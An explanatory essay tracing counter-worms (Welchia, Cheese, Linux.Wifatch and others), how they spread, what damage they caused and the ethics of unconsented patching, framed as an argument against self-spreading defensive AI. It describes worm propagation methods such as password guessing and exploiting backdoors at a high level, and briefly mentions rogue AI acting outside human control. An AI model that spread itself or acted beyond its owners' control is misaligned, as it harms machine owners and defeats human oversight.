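# Counter-worms from Welchia to Hajime, and the case against self-spreading defensive AI

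## What a counter-worm is and how it spreads

A counter-worm is a program that spreads itself between computers, without their owners' permission, to remove other malicious software or close the security hole that software uses. Programmers have released several since 2001. The best known are Welchia (2003), Linux.Wifatch (2014) and Hajime (2016). Counter-worms are also called white, good or benevolent worms. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don’t Work*, preferred "white" to "good" because a computer's owner may not consider the worm's actions beneficial. More recent proposals apply the idea to AI, using self-spreading AI programs against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

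### Terms and steps

Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, relied on a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that lets an outsider in. The flaw was in IIS, Microsoft's web server, and the security firm eEye had published it about a month before the outbreak. An *exploit* is the code that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is the software change that removes it. Code Red could enter only servers whose owners had not installed the patch.

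A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without a person's help. Its *payload* is whatever it does on a machine besides spreading. For example, the second version of Code Red carried instructions to flood the White House website with traffic. *Scanning* means sending probes to many addresses to find machines the worm can enter. A *botnet* is a set of compromised machines that one operator controls, and worms are a common way to build one.

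A worm finds a target, enters it, copies itself across and runs its payload, and the new copy then repeats these steps. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes how Code Red did this. On each infected server, 99 parallel threads tried the exploit on randomly generated internet addresses, while a hundredth thread sometimes defaced the server's web pages.

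The first version had a bug in step one. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same lists of addresses, and the worm infected few machines. Someone fixed the bug and released a new version on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that the new version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

### How fast a worm grows

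The usual model of this growth comes from the study of epidemics. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number of infected machines at time t, and β (the contact rate) the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and enter per unit of time at the start, when hardly any others carry the worm. Then

dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N

The left side is the rate at which the number of infected machines grows. On the right, βI is the number of machines the worm would newly infect per unit of time if every target were still uninfected, and (N − I)/N is the fraction that still are. Early on, that fraction is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β (about 0.693/β). Later, more and more probes reach machines that already carry the worm, and the curve flattens into an S shape.

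β depends on how many addresses a copy probes per unit of time and on how many of those addresses hold a vulnerable machine. A flaw in popular software therefore makes for a faster worm, and patching makes for a slower one. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to records of Code Red's probes and found a β of about 1.8 per hour on 19 July, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. The same code became active again on 1 August, after owners had had eleven days to patch, and managed only about 0.7 per hour, a doubling every 59 minutes.

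Suppose a worm has infected one of 100,000 vulnerable machines and has a doubling time of 10 minutes, so β is about 0.069 per minute. In the exact solution of the equation, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, I/(N − I), doubles every ln 2/β throughout the outbreak. The ratio starts at 1 to 99,999 and reaches 1 to 1 when the worm holds half the machines. This takes log₂(99,999), or about 16.6, doublings, which is 166 minutes (2 hours 46 minutes). Unchecked exponential growth would reach 50,000 machines in 15.6 doublings, so the wasted probes delay the worm by only one doubling.

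The worm spreads slowly at first and reaches about 1% of the machines after 100 minutes. It reaches half of them 66 minutes later, and 99% after another 66.

As Staniford and colleagues state, the model assumes that N stays fixed, so nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak. It also assumes that all infected machines are equally fast, pick targets at random and stay infected. A counter-worm is designed to break the last assumption, so a race between two worms needs a fuller model. The equation doesn't include the payload, so a counter-worm with a ten-minute doubling time sends as many probes as a malicious worm with the same scanner. If its author notices a bug after 2 hours 46 minutes, the bug is already on 50,000 machines that belong to other people.

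### Three questions to ask of a counter-worm

1. Does it enter through an exploit or a guessed password?
2. Did the owner agree?
3. What does it change on the machine: does it delete malware, install a patch, close a port (a numbered channel on which a program listens for connections) or disable the device?

Weaver and Ellis answer the first question in their definition. They count only worms that break in, reasoning that anyone with authorised access to a machine could install an ordinary update system instead.

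People disagree most about consent. In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that a useful payload cannot make a worm good, because worms succeed partly by running without the user's consent. One of his readers answered that nobody has a right to run a vulnerable server on a public network, any more than to start a fire and keep the fire brigade away from it. The comparison works well for a machine that is already attacking others, but less well for one that is vulnerable and has not yet been broken into.

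The changes a counter-worm makes differ in how long they last and how they affect the owner. If it deletes malware but leaves the vulnerability, the next worm can enter the same way. Closing a port may keep intruders out, but may also cut off a service the owner was using. Disabling the device ends the danger to everyone else, but the owner loses the device.

### Reaper and the Xerox worms

Popular histories of counter-worms often begin with Reaper. In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a demonstration program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving, and then wrote Reaper. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes Reaper as moving through the network, looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

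In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson describes a much tamer episode than the legend. Both programs travelled through a resource-sharing system that the operators of the other computers had agreed to install, so neither had to break in. Creeper could have reached at most 28 machines, and his group ran it only a few times. He had worried that a bug might leave a program copying itself forever. Reaper had the related problem of knowing when its job was finished, but with 28 machines it could keep a list of those it had visited. When the interviewer asked whether something similar might clear malware from today's networks, Tomlinson said he did not think it practical, though he had considered the idea for only 45 seconds.

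So Reaper did a counter-worm's job with the operators' permission. Shoch and Hupp's own experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto also had permission, and had no malware to remove, but they still went wrong.

The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote worms to use the idle machines. Each copy, or segment, queried one address after another until an idle machine replied, then sent it a request to restart and run the segment's program. The machine had to accept the request, because nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart. To reassure their colleagues, they left out any code that could write to a local disk.

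Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. Any machine they restarted soon loaded the worm and crashed again. They suspected that one segment, the worm's copy on a single machine, had been corrupted on its way between machines. Each new segment then failed as it started, so the worm remained one segment short and kept looking for another machine. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, but Shoch and Hupp had built in a kill switch, a special network message that made all running segments quit. It stopped the worm, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building.

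Shoch and Hupp also found ways for a worm to grow too large without any corrupted code. If someone disconnected the link between two halves of the network, the two segments of a small worm, one in each half, stopped receiving each other's reports, and each recruited a replacement. When the link was restored, there were two worms. Shoch and Hupp added more error checking and a separate monitoring program that could shut down a worm that grew past a set limit, and later worms ran for weeks without trouble. This is some evidence that self-spreading programs can be controlled, though Shoch and Hupp were working in a single building, with one type of computer and users who knew them.

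### Cheese, Code Green and CRclean

Cheese, which appeared in May 2001, was a counter-worm in the full sense because its author released it, it copied itself, and the owners of the computers it infected had no say. *Cheese Worm* (Lee, 2001), a message from South Korea's computer emergency team, dates the worm's discovery to about 14 May and reproduces a comment from the code saying that the author wrote it "to try and do some good".

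The good concerned the victims of an earlier worm. In March 2001 the Lion worm had spread among Linux servers through a flaw in BIND, the software that translates internet names into addresses. At least one version came with an exploit that left a root shell on port 10008, that is, a command line with full control of the machine, open to anyone who connected. CERT/CC's *The "cheese" Worm* (2001), an incident note from the emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out what Cheese did with it:

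1. It scanned blocks of addresses for machines that accepted connections on port 10008.
2. It connected and sent commands to the open shell.
3. Those commands made the machine download a copy of Cheese from the attacking machine, unpack it and start it.
4. The new copy deleted every line that mentioned the command shell from the file listing the machine's network services, restarted those services, and began to scan in its turn. It continued until something killed the process.

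Cheese needed neither an exploit nor a password because it entered through a backdoor left by a previous intruder. Kevin Houle of CERT/CC told The Register, in *‘Friendly’ Cheese worm reveals many compromised boxes*, that it was perhaps the first successful worm to work from an existing compromise. He also warned that very little editing would make it destructive.

Cheese could close an open root shell, which is about the worst condition a server can be in, on machines whose owners had noticed nothing. But *Net Worm.Linux.cheese*, written by Raiu for the antivirus firm Kaspersky, points out that it did not repair the underlying flaw. The next attacker could therefore get in by the original route. (Raiu also blames the Ramen worm for the backdoors, while CERT/CC connects port 10008 with Lion.) The deletion was also crude, removing any service whose entry mentioned the shell, no matter who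 had put it there. Cheese ran under the name of a common web server program and kept its files in a hidden directory, though an author with honest intentions had little reason to keep the owner from finding out. *Crackers*, an eWeek editorial against such help, took this concealment as proof of irresponsible coding.

Code Red II, a new worm that used the same IIS flaw as Code Red, appeared that August and installed a backdoor with unrestricted remote access. Microsoft's *Tool to Remove Obvious Effects of the Code Red II Worm* deleted the worm's files, restarted the machine to clear its memory and offered to switch off IIS permanently. Microsoft cautioned that the tool did not replace the patch. The tool also couldn't help machines whose owners never ran it, which were the machines two programmers now had in mind.

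On 1 September 2001, someone using the name Herbert HexXer posted the code for Code Green to BugTraq, a mailing list about security flaws. The program was meant to fix machines still infected with Code Red. Readers could assemble and use it, but HexXer disclaimed responsibility for any damage. Markus Kern published a similar program, CRclean, which he had deliberately broken. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching*, a summary of a ZDNet article, interprets the two programs as an ultimatum to owners to patch their systems or have somebody else do it for them.

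Both men published code and left readers to decide whether to release it. This was a weak safeguard for Code Green, since any reader who could compile a program could have released it, whereas a reader would have had to fix CRclean first. Weaver and Ellis list Code Green among the white worms that people had written, and Welchia among those that people had released. Welchia was released two years later against a worm called Blaster.

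## Welchia against Blaster, 2003

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows and offered a patch for it. The flaw was in remote procedure call (RPC), a service that lets a program on one computer run a procedure on another. Windows ran this service by default, and an outsider who sent it a carefully malformed message could take complete control of the machine.

Owners had plenty of warning. Donelan's slides for the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*, list a CERT/CC advisory on 17 July, two from the US Department of Homeland Security before the end of the month, and extensive press coverage. The security researcher HD Moore published a working exploit on 26 July. Blaster, a worm that used it, appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch.

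Blaster's author had copied Moore's code and added a scanner. An infected machine worked through addresses in order, 20 at a time, and attacked any that accepted a connection. In the first few hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, which corresponds to a contact rate β of about 4.6 per hour, compared with 1.8 for Code Red. Infected machines were programmed to start flooding Microsoft's update site, windowsupdate.com, with traffic on 16 August. In response, Microsoft removed the site's entries from the internet's address directory. Callers to Microsoft's free helpline waited two hours. Nineteen research universities spent an average of almost $300,000 each over five weeks to recover from Blaster and its variants.

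Welchia appeared on 18 August, one week after Blaster. Some antivirus firms called it Nachi, and others treated it as a Blaster variant. In *RE*, a reply sent to the Full Disclosure mailing list that day, Copley (2003) quotes a subscriber's guess that Welchia's author had been following a discussion there about writing an anti-Blaster worm.

### What Welchia did on a machine

Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, describes the worm's operation in detail. In outline, it went like this:

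1. The worm checked that its machine was online, then pinged one address after another. A ping is a short message that asks whether a machine is there, and most machines answer automatically.
2. It sent an exploit to each machine that answered. This used either the RPC flaw or a flaw in the IIS 5.0 web server that had been public since March.
3. The newly entered machine connected back to the attacking one and fetched a copy of the worm.
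4. The copy installed two background services, one for the worm and one for a small file-transfer server that would hand out further copies. Both had names and descriptions that imitated ordinary Windows services.
5. The copy stopped any running program named "msblast" and deleted Blaster's file.
6. If Microsoft's RPC patch was missing, the copy downloaded it from Microsoft's website and installed it.
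7. It restarted the machine to make the patch take effect, and began to ping other addresses.
8. Once the machine's clock showed the year 2004, it removed itself.

Unlike Cheese, which had left the original flaw open, Welchia tried to install a patch on the machines it infected. But it broke in to do so, and no owner had agreed to the installation or the restart.

The best evidence that the repair could work comes from a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave open to attack so they can record what happens. *MSBLAST.D (W32/Nachi) Worm*, a page from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reproduces the log of a Windows XP honeypot that caught Welchia on 19 August. The log shows Microsoft's patch being installed at 15:17:39. The machine restarted, and its logging service was running again at 15:19:12. Ten seconds later the honeypot sent its first ping, to the lowest address in its block of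 the network.

### Which machines it could patch

The RPC flaw affected Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003. Welchia carried links to eight versions of the patch, for Windows 2000 and XP in English, Korean, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. (Griffith's text also mentions Japan, but none of the links he reproduces leads to a Japanese patch.) Welchia could therefore infect a French or German copy of Windows XP, remove Blaster and start pinging neighbouring machines without fixing the RPC flaw.

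Many companies let their computers reach the web only through a proxy, an intermediate server that passes requests on. Griffith notes that Welchia did not use its host's proxy settings, so its requests to download the patch failed at the firewall. It could still spread inside the company, so these networks received the worm's traffic without the patch.

Welchia's cleanup was also limited. It identified Blaster by name, and according to Griffith it removed only the original variant. The patch it fetched fixed only the RPC flaw, so a web server that Welchia had entered through the IIS flaw remained open to attack by the same route.

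There seems to be no count of how often the installation failed on machines for which Welchia did have a patch. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warns that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the machine vulnerable and cause trouble when the owner later tried to install the patch normally. The worm's patch did not appear in the list of installed programs, where an owner might have checked for it. For some versions of Windows, Microsoft's recovery instructions told administrators to delete any system record of the patch and then install a newer patch that replaced the original.

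Other side effects appeared in the first day or two. Copley mentions systems that restarted repeatedly. Symantec warned that the worm could crash the RPC service on Windows 2000 and make the machine unstable (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). Welchia also left a file-transfer server on every infected machine. Ken Dunham of the security firm iDefense objected that a malicious intruder might exploit the port Welchia opened for its new victims to connect to. Cheese had entered machines through a port left open in a similar way.

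### The ping flood

Welchia's pinging had the side effect of bringing down networks. Blaster had tried to connect to each address directly, while Welchia pinged first and sent its exploit only to machines that answered. This skipped empty addresses efficiently, but every copy sent out a continuous stream of small packets.

In the Hong Kong log, the honeypot sent 77 pings in about 0.82 seconds, or about 93 a second. At that rate, one copy of Welchia would cover a block of 65,536 addresses in just under 12 minutes. Each packet was 92 bytes, so one machine sent about 68 kilobits a second, which would have had little noticeable effect on an office network of the time. At the same rate, 5,000 machines would send about 465,000 packets, or 340 megabits, a second, not counting replies.

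Welchia also sent much of this traffic to nearby addresses. Griffith lists four methods for choosing targets:

| Addresses to ping | Number | Flaw used on machines that answer |
|---|---:|---|
| The infected machine's own block | 65,536 | RPC |
| Three neighbouring blocks | 196,608 | RPC |
| One block from a built-in list of 76 | 65,536 | IIS web server |
| Addresses chosen at random from wider ranges | 65,536 | Either |

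The first two methods cover 262,144 addresses close to the infected machine. In a large organisation, many of these belong to the organisation. Companies often give their internal computers addresses from ranges reserved for private use, and Donelan points out that Welchia scanned these ranges too. That scanning traffic stays inside the company's own network.

Searching nearby addresses helped Welchia find unpatched computers quickly, because if one machine in an office lacked the patch, the others probably did too. But hundreds or thousands of copies could end up pinging the same few address blocks at once. They couldn't divide the work, so each copy swept addresses that others had already swept. The worm also stayed on machines after patching them and kept scanning until 2004.

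A company's firewall was little help once a worm was inside, and an employee's laptop could carry one in. Patrick Evans, Symantec's regional manager for Africa, said that companies were seeing many internal infections, even those with perimeter defences against Blaster. He expected large, dispersed organisations to need weeks or months to install the patch everywhere.

Donelan's slides include a chart of ping traffic on one network, with a vertical scale that runs to 180,000 packets a second. About 1,900 machines sending at the honeypot's rate would produce that much traffic. Welchia did not hit all networks equally, which Donelan calls an "edge effect". An operator watching the middle of the internet might see little while a customer's internal network was failing.

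Symantec first rated Welchia at level 2 on its five-level scale, then raised it to level 4 because of reports of severe disruption on the internal networks of large companies (Symantec, 2003). In some cases the ping flood had cut users off from critical resources. Evans added that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Administrators needed a working network to send out the patch, and Welchia was using up the network's capacity to deliver the same patch.

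### Outages at Air Canada, the US Navy and the State Department

Air Canada was among the first organisations to report trouble. On Tuesday 19 August it had to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country, according to Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. Long queues formed in Vancouver, and the worm also affected the call centre in Toronto. The airline was still recovering from the previous week's power blackout. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the worm had not attacked flight operations systems. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* adds that Welchia interfered with Kentucky state computers that handled vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support.

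A second worm, Sobig.F, began spreading by e-mail at almost the same time, so some of that week's slow networks may have had nothing to do with Welchia. The US Navy's case is clearer, because the Navy identified the worm and described how it got through.

The Navy Marine Corps Intranet had escaped Blaster. Its antivirus software could recognise Blaster's code. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and planned to install it that week. Welchia first struck at 3:05 p.m., according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). By the night of Monday, 18 August, Symantec had an update that recognised Welchia, but thousands of computers were already infected. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs almost stopped. E-mail and some shared drives were also affected, but the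 Navy kept the network running.

Other accounts put the damage higher. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* reports that the worm disrupted about two thirds of some 100,000 computers. Weaver (2003), in *Re*, a message to BugTraq, relayed a claim that three quarters of the network was unusable, which he thought should settle the argument over defensive worms. The estimates may measure different kinds of disruption, such as a slow web connection or a computer that its user cannot work on at all.

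The recovery took most of the week. According to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), the worm was still affecting about 5,000 computers on the morning of 21 August. Some were at small, remote sites where the contractor could not install the fix over the network and had to send people. By 22 August the network was about 95% operational.

Welchia did the Navy almost no good, because no Blaster infection had been reported on the intranet and the Navy was about to install the same patch the worm carried. A defender of Welchia could correctly reply that the network was open to attack, and that a malicious worm with a new signature would have entered just as easily and might have destroyed data. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's senior officials, said it would have been nice to have pushed the patch out two days earlier. But the Navy had delayed the patch to check that it would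 not break its computers, and Welchia installed it without that check.

Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that officials found Welchia on the State Department's unclassified network in Washington one Tuesday in September, weeks after the original outbreak. They closed the connection to embassies and consulates at noon while they assessed the damage, and restored service by 9 p.m. During the shutdown, consular staff abroad could not check visa applicants' names against the Consular Lookout and Support System, a database of people with suspected criminal or terrorist links.

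Accounts differ on whether the worm reached the database. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quotes an internal message to embassies that blamed a virus "found in the system". In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, spokeswoman Mary Swann denied this and said the department had disconnected the database purely as a precaution. If she was right, the worm slowed e-mail and the department's response caused the rest of the outage. Welchia is still responsible for much of the disruption, because staff who find an unknown program on a government network cannot assume it was written to help. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the department could not say whether the infection had begun in the United States or overseas.

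### How much of Blaster's decline was due to Welchia?

Nobody knows how many machines Welchia patched. Nextgov's report on the State Department said Welchia had infected hundreds of thousands. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* gave a figure of about 700,000 for Blaster and Welchia together. Both figures count infections, and for the reasons above, Welchia did not always patch the machines it infected. Virus Bulletin (2003), a trade magazine, logged 857 incidents of Nachi (Welchia) in August against 342 of Blaster, even though Blaster had a week's start. This suggests that Welchia caused a lot of trouble, but the magazine counted reports, and companies with flooded networks had a strong reason to file them.

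Researchers at the University of Michigan tracked Blaster's decline with a network telescope, a block of about 16 million unused addresses, or one in every 256 addresses on the internet. Since no real computers use these addresses, any traffic sent to them comes from worms, other scanners, misconfigured machines or replies to forged traffic.

Observed Blaster sources peaked at nearly 15,000 in a single hour. The number began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days. The steep part of the decline was therefore over by about 16 August, two days before Welchia appeared. Symantec's data also show a sharp decline. The firm's Oliver Friedrichs said on 18 August that Blaster had infected more than 572,000 machines and was spreading at about 15% of its peak rate (Naraine, 2003, *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*).

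About 85% of the fall in Blaster's rate of spread came before Welchia could have had any effect. Owners patched their machines or took them off the network, and organisations filtered the worm's traffic. Copley, writing on Welchia's first day, thought Blaster itself had already prompted a vast number of users to upgrade.

The telescope data show little sign that Welchia removed the remaining Blaster infections. The number of Blaster sources rose around 19 August, as Welchia began to spread, though some of the extra sources may have been Welchia, since both worms attacked the same port. By the end of the month the number had levelled off, and it stayed steady for several months while Welchia was still active. If Welchia had been removing Blaster faster than Blaster could infect new machines, the number should have fallen.

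If Welchia had been holding Blaster back, Blaster should have recovered when Welchia expired in January 2004. The researchers saw little change that month, but Microsoft also released a Blaster removal tool on 6 January, which by the company's count cleaned 8 million computers. The two events should have pushed the number of infections in opposite directions, so the lack of change doesn't isolate the effect of either. In August and September 2004, more than 200,000 addresses were still sending Blaster's probes to the telescope.

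When a machine stops scanning, the telescope data don't show whether Welchia or the owner patched it, a new firewall blocked it, or someone switched it off. The telescope was also poor at detecting Welchia. Donelan warned that telescopes would miss many of its infections because the worm concentrated on nearby networks. Welchia also pinged an address before attacking it, and unused addresses normally don't reply. The researchers compared their Blaster data with firewall logs from around the internet and found that neither source had recorded infection attempts from nearly 95% of networks. Their highest count for one day was 106,000 machines, compared with Microsoft's figure of 8 million.

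A telescope cannot detect a vulnerable machine that has never caught a worm, and Welchia may have done the most good by patching such machines. The Michigan team found that Blaster kept moving to new machines. Of the addresses sending its probes a year later, 99.5% had not appeared in the original outbreak. Many of these were probably old machines with new addresses, but even when the researchers grouped addresses into blocks of 256, 73% of the later ones were new. Every machine that Welchia patched in August 2003 was one fewer for Blaster to move to. The patch also blocked other malware from using the RPC flaw, such as SDBot, which installed a backdoor that gave an intruder remote control of the computer.

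Donelan's slides support another argument for Welchia. He found that phone calls, e-mails and press coverage were about as effective as doing nothing at getting home users to repair their computers. The Michigan researchers likewise concluded that the remaining Blaster victims either did not know about the infection or did not care enough to act. Welchia required no action from the owner, so it could deliver a patch that nobody else was going to install on an English-language home PC with an ordinary internet connection.

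The argument is plausible, and the Hong Kong log shows that the mechanism worked at least once. But the benefit would have been greatest on scattered home computers, while much of the recorded harm fell on organisations such as the Navy, whose technical staff could install the patch themselves but needed a working network to do it. Welchia probably patched many machines, possibly a great many, without contributing much to Blaster's decline.

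### The expiry date and the second version

Welchia's author evidently did not mean it to run forever. Dunham suggested in Naraine's article that the 2004 expiry date was meant to let the worm spread and patch until most computers were safe. The date also let administrators remove the worm from the first day by setting an infected computer's clock to 2004 and restarting it. Griffith notes that the file-transfer server's program file stayed behind and had to be deleted by hand.

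The expiry date was far less useful for stopping the worm in an emergency. Shoch and Hupp had been able to stop their runaway worm at Xerox with a single network message, but Griffith's account of Welchia mentions no way for its author to do the same. The flooding was obvious within two days of release, but the worm was not set to expire until 136 days after release, and the State Department's outage happened in between. The usefulness of an expiry date depends on how well the author can guess, before release, how long the program will do more good than harm.

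Welchia's expiry date mostly worked. *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a book chapter by the antivirus researcher Peter Szor, shows the record of a honeypot that his colleague Frederic Perriot ran from August 2003 to February 2004. By the new year it had logged about 30,000 different attacking systems from one DSL network. Then Welchia's pings dropped suddenly. The Hong Kong researchers saw a more gradual fall after 1 January and still received several thousand pings a day that month.

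The design of the date check may explain the stragglers. According to Griffith, the worm checked the date when it started up, so a copy on a machine that nobody restarted could have kept running into the new year. The worm also relied on the machine's own clock, which could be wrong. Griffith adds that the year had to be exactly 2004 for the check to work. If a copy survived until 2005 on a machine with a slow clock, the copies it spread from then on would have had no working expiry date.

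A second version of Welchia appeared in February 2004. *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, by Ullrich, reports that it exploited the two original flaws and two more in other Windows services. It patched the RPC flaw on some versions of Windows and removed files left by MyDoom, a worm that had spread widely by e-mail earlier that year. MyDoom was harder for a counter-worm to deal with because people infected their machines by opening an attachment, and patching the RPC flaw would not stop them from opening another. Ullrich reported about 70,000 additional machines scanning the ports that the new version attacked.

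Szor says this version had an expiry date too, three months after its release. He also notes that worm authors often got such timers wrong, and that other people sometimes altered a worm's code so that it never expired. The author of a counter-worm can decide when the original copies stop, but anyone who captures one can remove the expiry date and release the worm again.

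## Linux.Wifatch on home routers, 2014 to 2015

Linux.Wifatch was a counter-worm that a router owner first noticed in November 2014. It ran on home routers, internet-connected cameras and video recorders, and it entered most of them by guessing the password. Welchia could rely on a patch that Microsoft had already put on its website, but Wifatch often had no patch to install, because a weak password is a bad setting rather than a bug in the code.

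### Default passwords and open Telnet

Telnet is an old protocol for logging in to a computer over a network and typing commands on it. Many routers and cameras shipped with Telnet switched on and a password that anyone could look up. In 2012 an anonymous hacker's botnet, Carna, found more than 1.2 million devices that accepted an empty or default login (Pa Pa, Suzuki and colleagues, *IoTPOT*, 2016). These devices also suited criminals because they were online day and night and had no antivirus software.

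Few owners were going to secure their routers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk* cites the security firm Tripwire's finding that 46% of consumers and 30% of technology professionals kept the default password on their routers. Some routers had been on sale for years without a security update. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a policy researcher in Berlin, told the newspaper that buyers rarely asked for updates, so most manufacturers had little reason to provide them.

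This neglect harmed other people. In December 2014 a group called Lizard Squad knocked Sony's and Microsoft's gaming networks offline. The following month the security journalist Brian Krebs tracked down the malware behind the group's attack-for-hire service, LizardStresser (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015). According to *Vigilante Malware* (Paganini, 2019), the service relied on thousands of hacked home routers.

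In the spring of 2015, Pa Pa and colleagues ran a honeypot on 87 internet addresses for 81 days. It imitated the Telnet service of routers, cameras and recorders, and accepted any password. During that time 79,935 different hosts logged in and tried to download malware, or about one new intruder per address every two hours. A real device accepts only its own password, but even if only one intruder in ten had guessed it, the device would have been broken into in less than a day on average.

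### What Wifatch did on a device

The owner who discovered Wifatch found processes on his router that appeared to run from one directory but actually ran from another. So Wifatch disguised itself at first, as Cheese and Welchia had, but its developers otherwise hid very little. Symantec (2015) found that they had compressed the code without scrambling it, and had left in debugging messages that made it easier to analyse.

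Wifatch logged in to devices, usually over Telnet, and installed itself along with an interpreter for Perl, the language most of it was written in. It then joined a peer-to-peer network through which infected devices shared updates, including new patterns for recognising other malware. It removed any known malware it found on the device and shut down the Telnet service so that other intruders could not log in the same way.

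Criminal malware also locked out other intruders, so doing this did not prove good intentions. Pa Pa and colleagues observed one criminal family that deleted many of a device's standard commands to hinder rivals, and another that blocked incoming Telnet connections and killed competing malware. *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017) reports that Carna, too, had tried to delete the files of a rival called LightAidra and block its ports. Wifatch stood out because it had no code for attacking anyone and its authors left a message for the device's owner.

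Anyone who tried to connect to an infected device over Telnet saw a message from Wifatch's developers, which *Benevolent malware?* (Wanner, 2016) reproduces in full. They wrote that they had infected the device with "REINCARNA / Linux.Wifatch" and meant no harm. They asked the owner to disable Telnet, change the passwords or update the firmware, the software built into the device. They added that a reboot would remove Wifatch, but an unsecured device would catch it again, "or more harmful software".

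The message was more candid than anything in Cheese or Welchia, but it was a poor way to reach the people who needed it. Owners would see it only if they logged in over Telnet, and someone who had never changed the default password was unlikely to do that.

Wifatch had a separate module for Dahua video recorders. The module appeared to contain an exploit, and it set the recorders to reboot every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch could not properly defend these recorders and that its author settled for clearing out any running malware at regular intervals. At the attack rate Pa Pa and colleagues observed, a recorder with an open login would probably have been clean for only a small part of each week, but the reboots would still have forced criminals to keep breaking in.

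Wifatch made its changes in memory, so a reboot or a power cut brought back the open Telnet service and the default password. Symantec, quoted by SecurityWeek, later said of a similar worm, Hajime, that a lasting repair would require new firmware, and that the method of installing it differs from device to device and sometimes requires physical access. After each reboot, other malware could therefore infect the device before Wifatch did. If that malware blocked Telnet, Wifatch could not use Telnet to get back in and remove it.

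### How many devices Wifatch reached

To measure Wifatch's peer-to-peer network, Symantec introduced an "insider" into it and collected data over the summer of 2015, according to *The mysterious case of Linux.Wifatch*, a conference talk by one of the firm's researchers (Ballano, 2015). After several months of monitoring, Symantec estimated that the network contained tens of thousands of devices.

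SecurityWeek (2015) gives the firm's breakdown by country:

| Country | Share of infected devices |
|---|---:|
| China | about a third |
| Brazil | 16% |
| Mexico, India | 9% each |
| Vietnam, Italy, Turkey | 7% each |
| South Korea, United States | 5% each |

Other counts range from 10,000 to 100,000. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Wifatch's authors had entered more than 100,000 routers over a year. In February 2016 they claimed 60,000 nodes, according to The Hacker News (2016). A month later *REINCARNA* (2016), by the team running the IoTPOT honeypot, confirmed more than 10,000 infected hosts. These figures needn't conflict, because devices dropped out whenever they rebooted, so the total over a year should exceed the number infected at any one time. A honeypot also records only the hosts that contact it.

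Even 60,000 devices would be only 5% of the 1.2 million that Carna had found open in 2012. One obstacle was size, because Wifatch and its Perl interpreter were often too big for smaller routers. According to The Hacker News, Wifatch's developers planned to use most of their 60,000 nodes to connect to hundreds of thousands of these smaller devices and clean them remotely. They hoped to protect 150,000 to 200,000 devices from Lizard Squad, which claimed a botnet of 120,000 to 150,000. Nobody seems to have published the results of this plan.

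### The White Team's code and its answers

In early October 2015, a few days after Ballano's talk, a group calling itself the White Team published source code for Wifatch under a free software licence. The group proved its authorship by signing the release with the secret key it used to control the infected devices, as Softpedia's *Creators of the Benevolent Linux.Wifatch Malware Reveal Themselves* explains. Ballano confirmed the code was genuine.

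In answers to questions it expected, the White Team said it had written Wifatch to learn, to understand, for fun, and "for your (and our) security", in that order. It called the project altruistic and said it planned nothing malicious. It said it had kept quiet until then to avoid attention, especially from malware authors who might try to evade Wifatch.

The White Team cited the free software campaigner Richard Stallman's view that an ethical program needs a free licence and has to ask before acting, and it agreed with both conditions. Wifatch met only the first, so the team described it as "only half way there". The team felt bad about using other people's devices but argued that the benefits outweighed this: less scanning traffic, less electricity wasted on illegal bitcoin mining, fewer crashes from overheating, and fewer stolen passwords. It gave no figures for these benefits, so the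 argument depends on how much malware Wifatch removed.

Wifatch's developers also argued that they had not broken into any properly secured device. Wifatch mostly tried a few well-known passwords, such as "password", that anyone could have tried. This reasonably answers the charge that Wifatch created a new danger by getting in. It is a weaker defence of what happened afterwards, when the device was running a program that took orders from strangers.

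According to SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward*, the White Team withheld several parts from the release: the secret key, the code for infecting devices, part of the code for controlling them, and the scripts for building a working copy. Withholding these was justified, because a complete release would have given criminals a ready-made worm.

### Signed commands and the stolen key

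Symantec worried most about Wifatch's several general-purpose back doors, which let its author make an infected device do almost anything. The firm had seen no abuse of them, but the author could still abuse them later.

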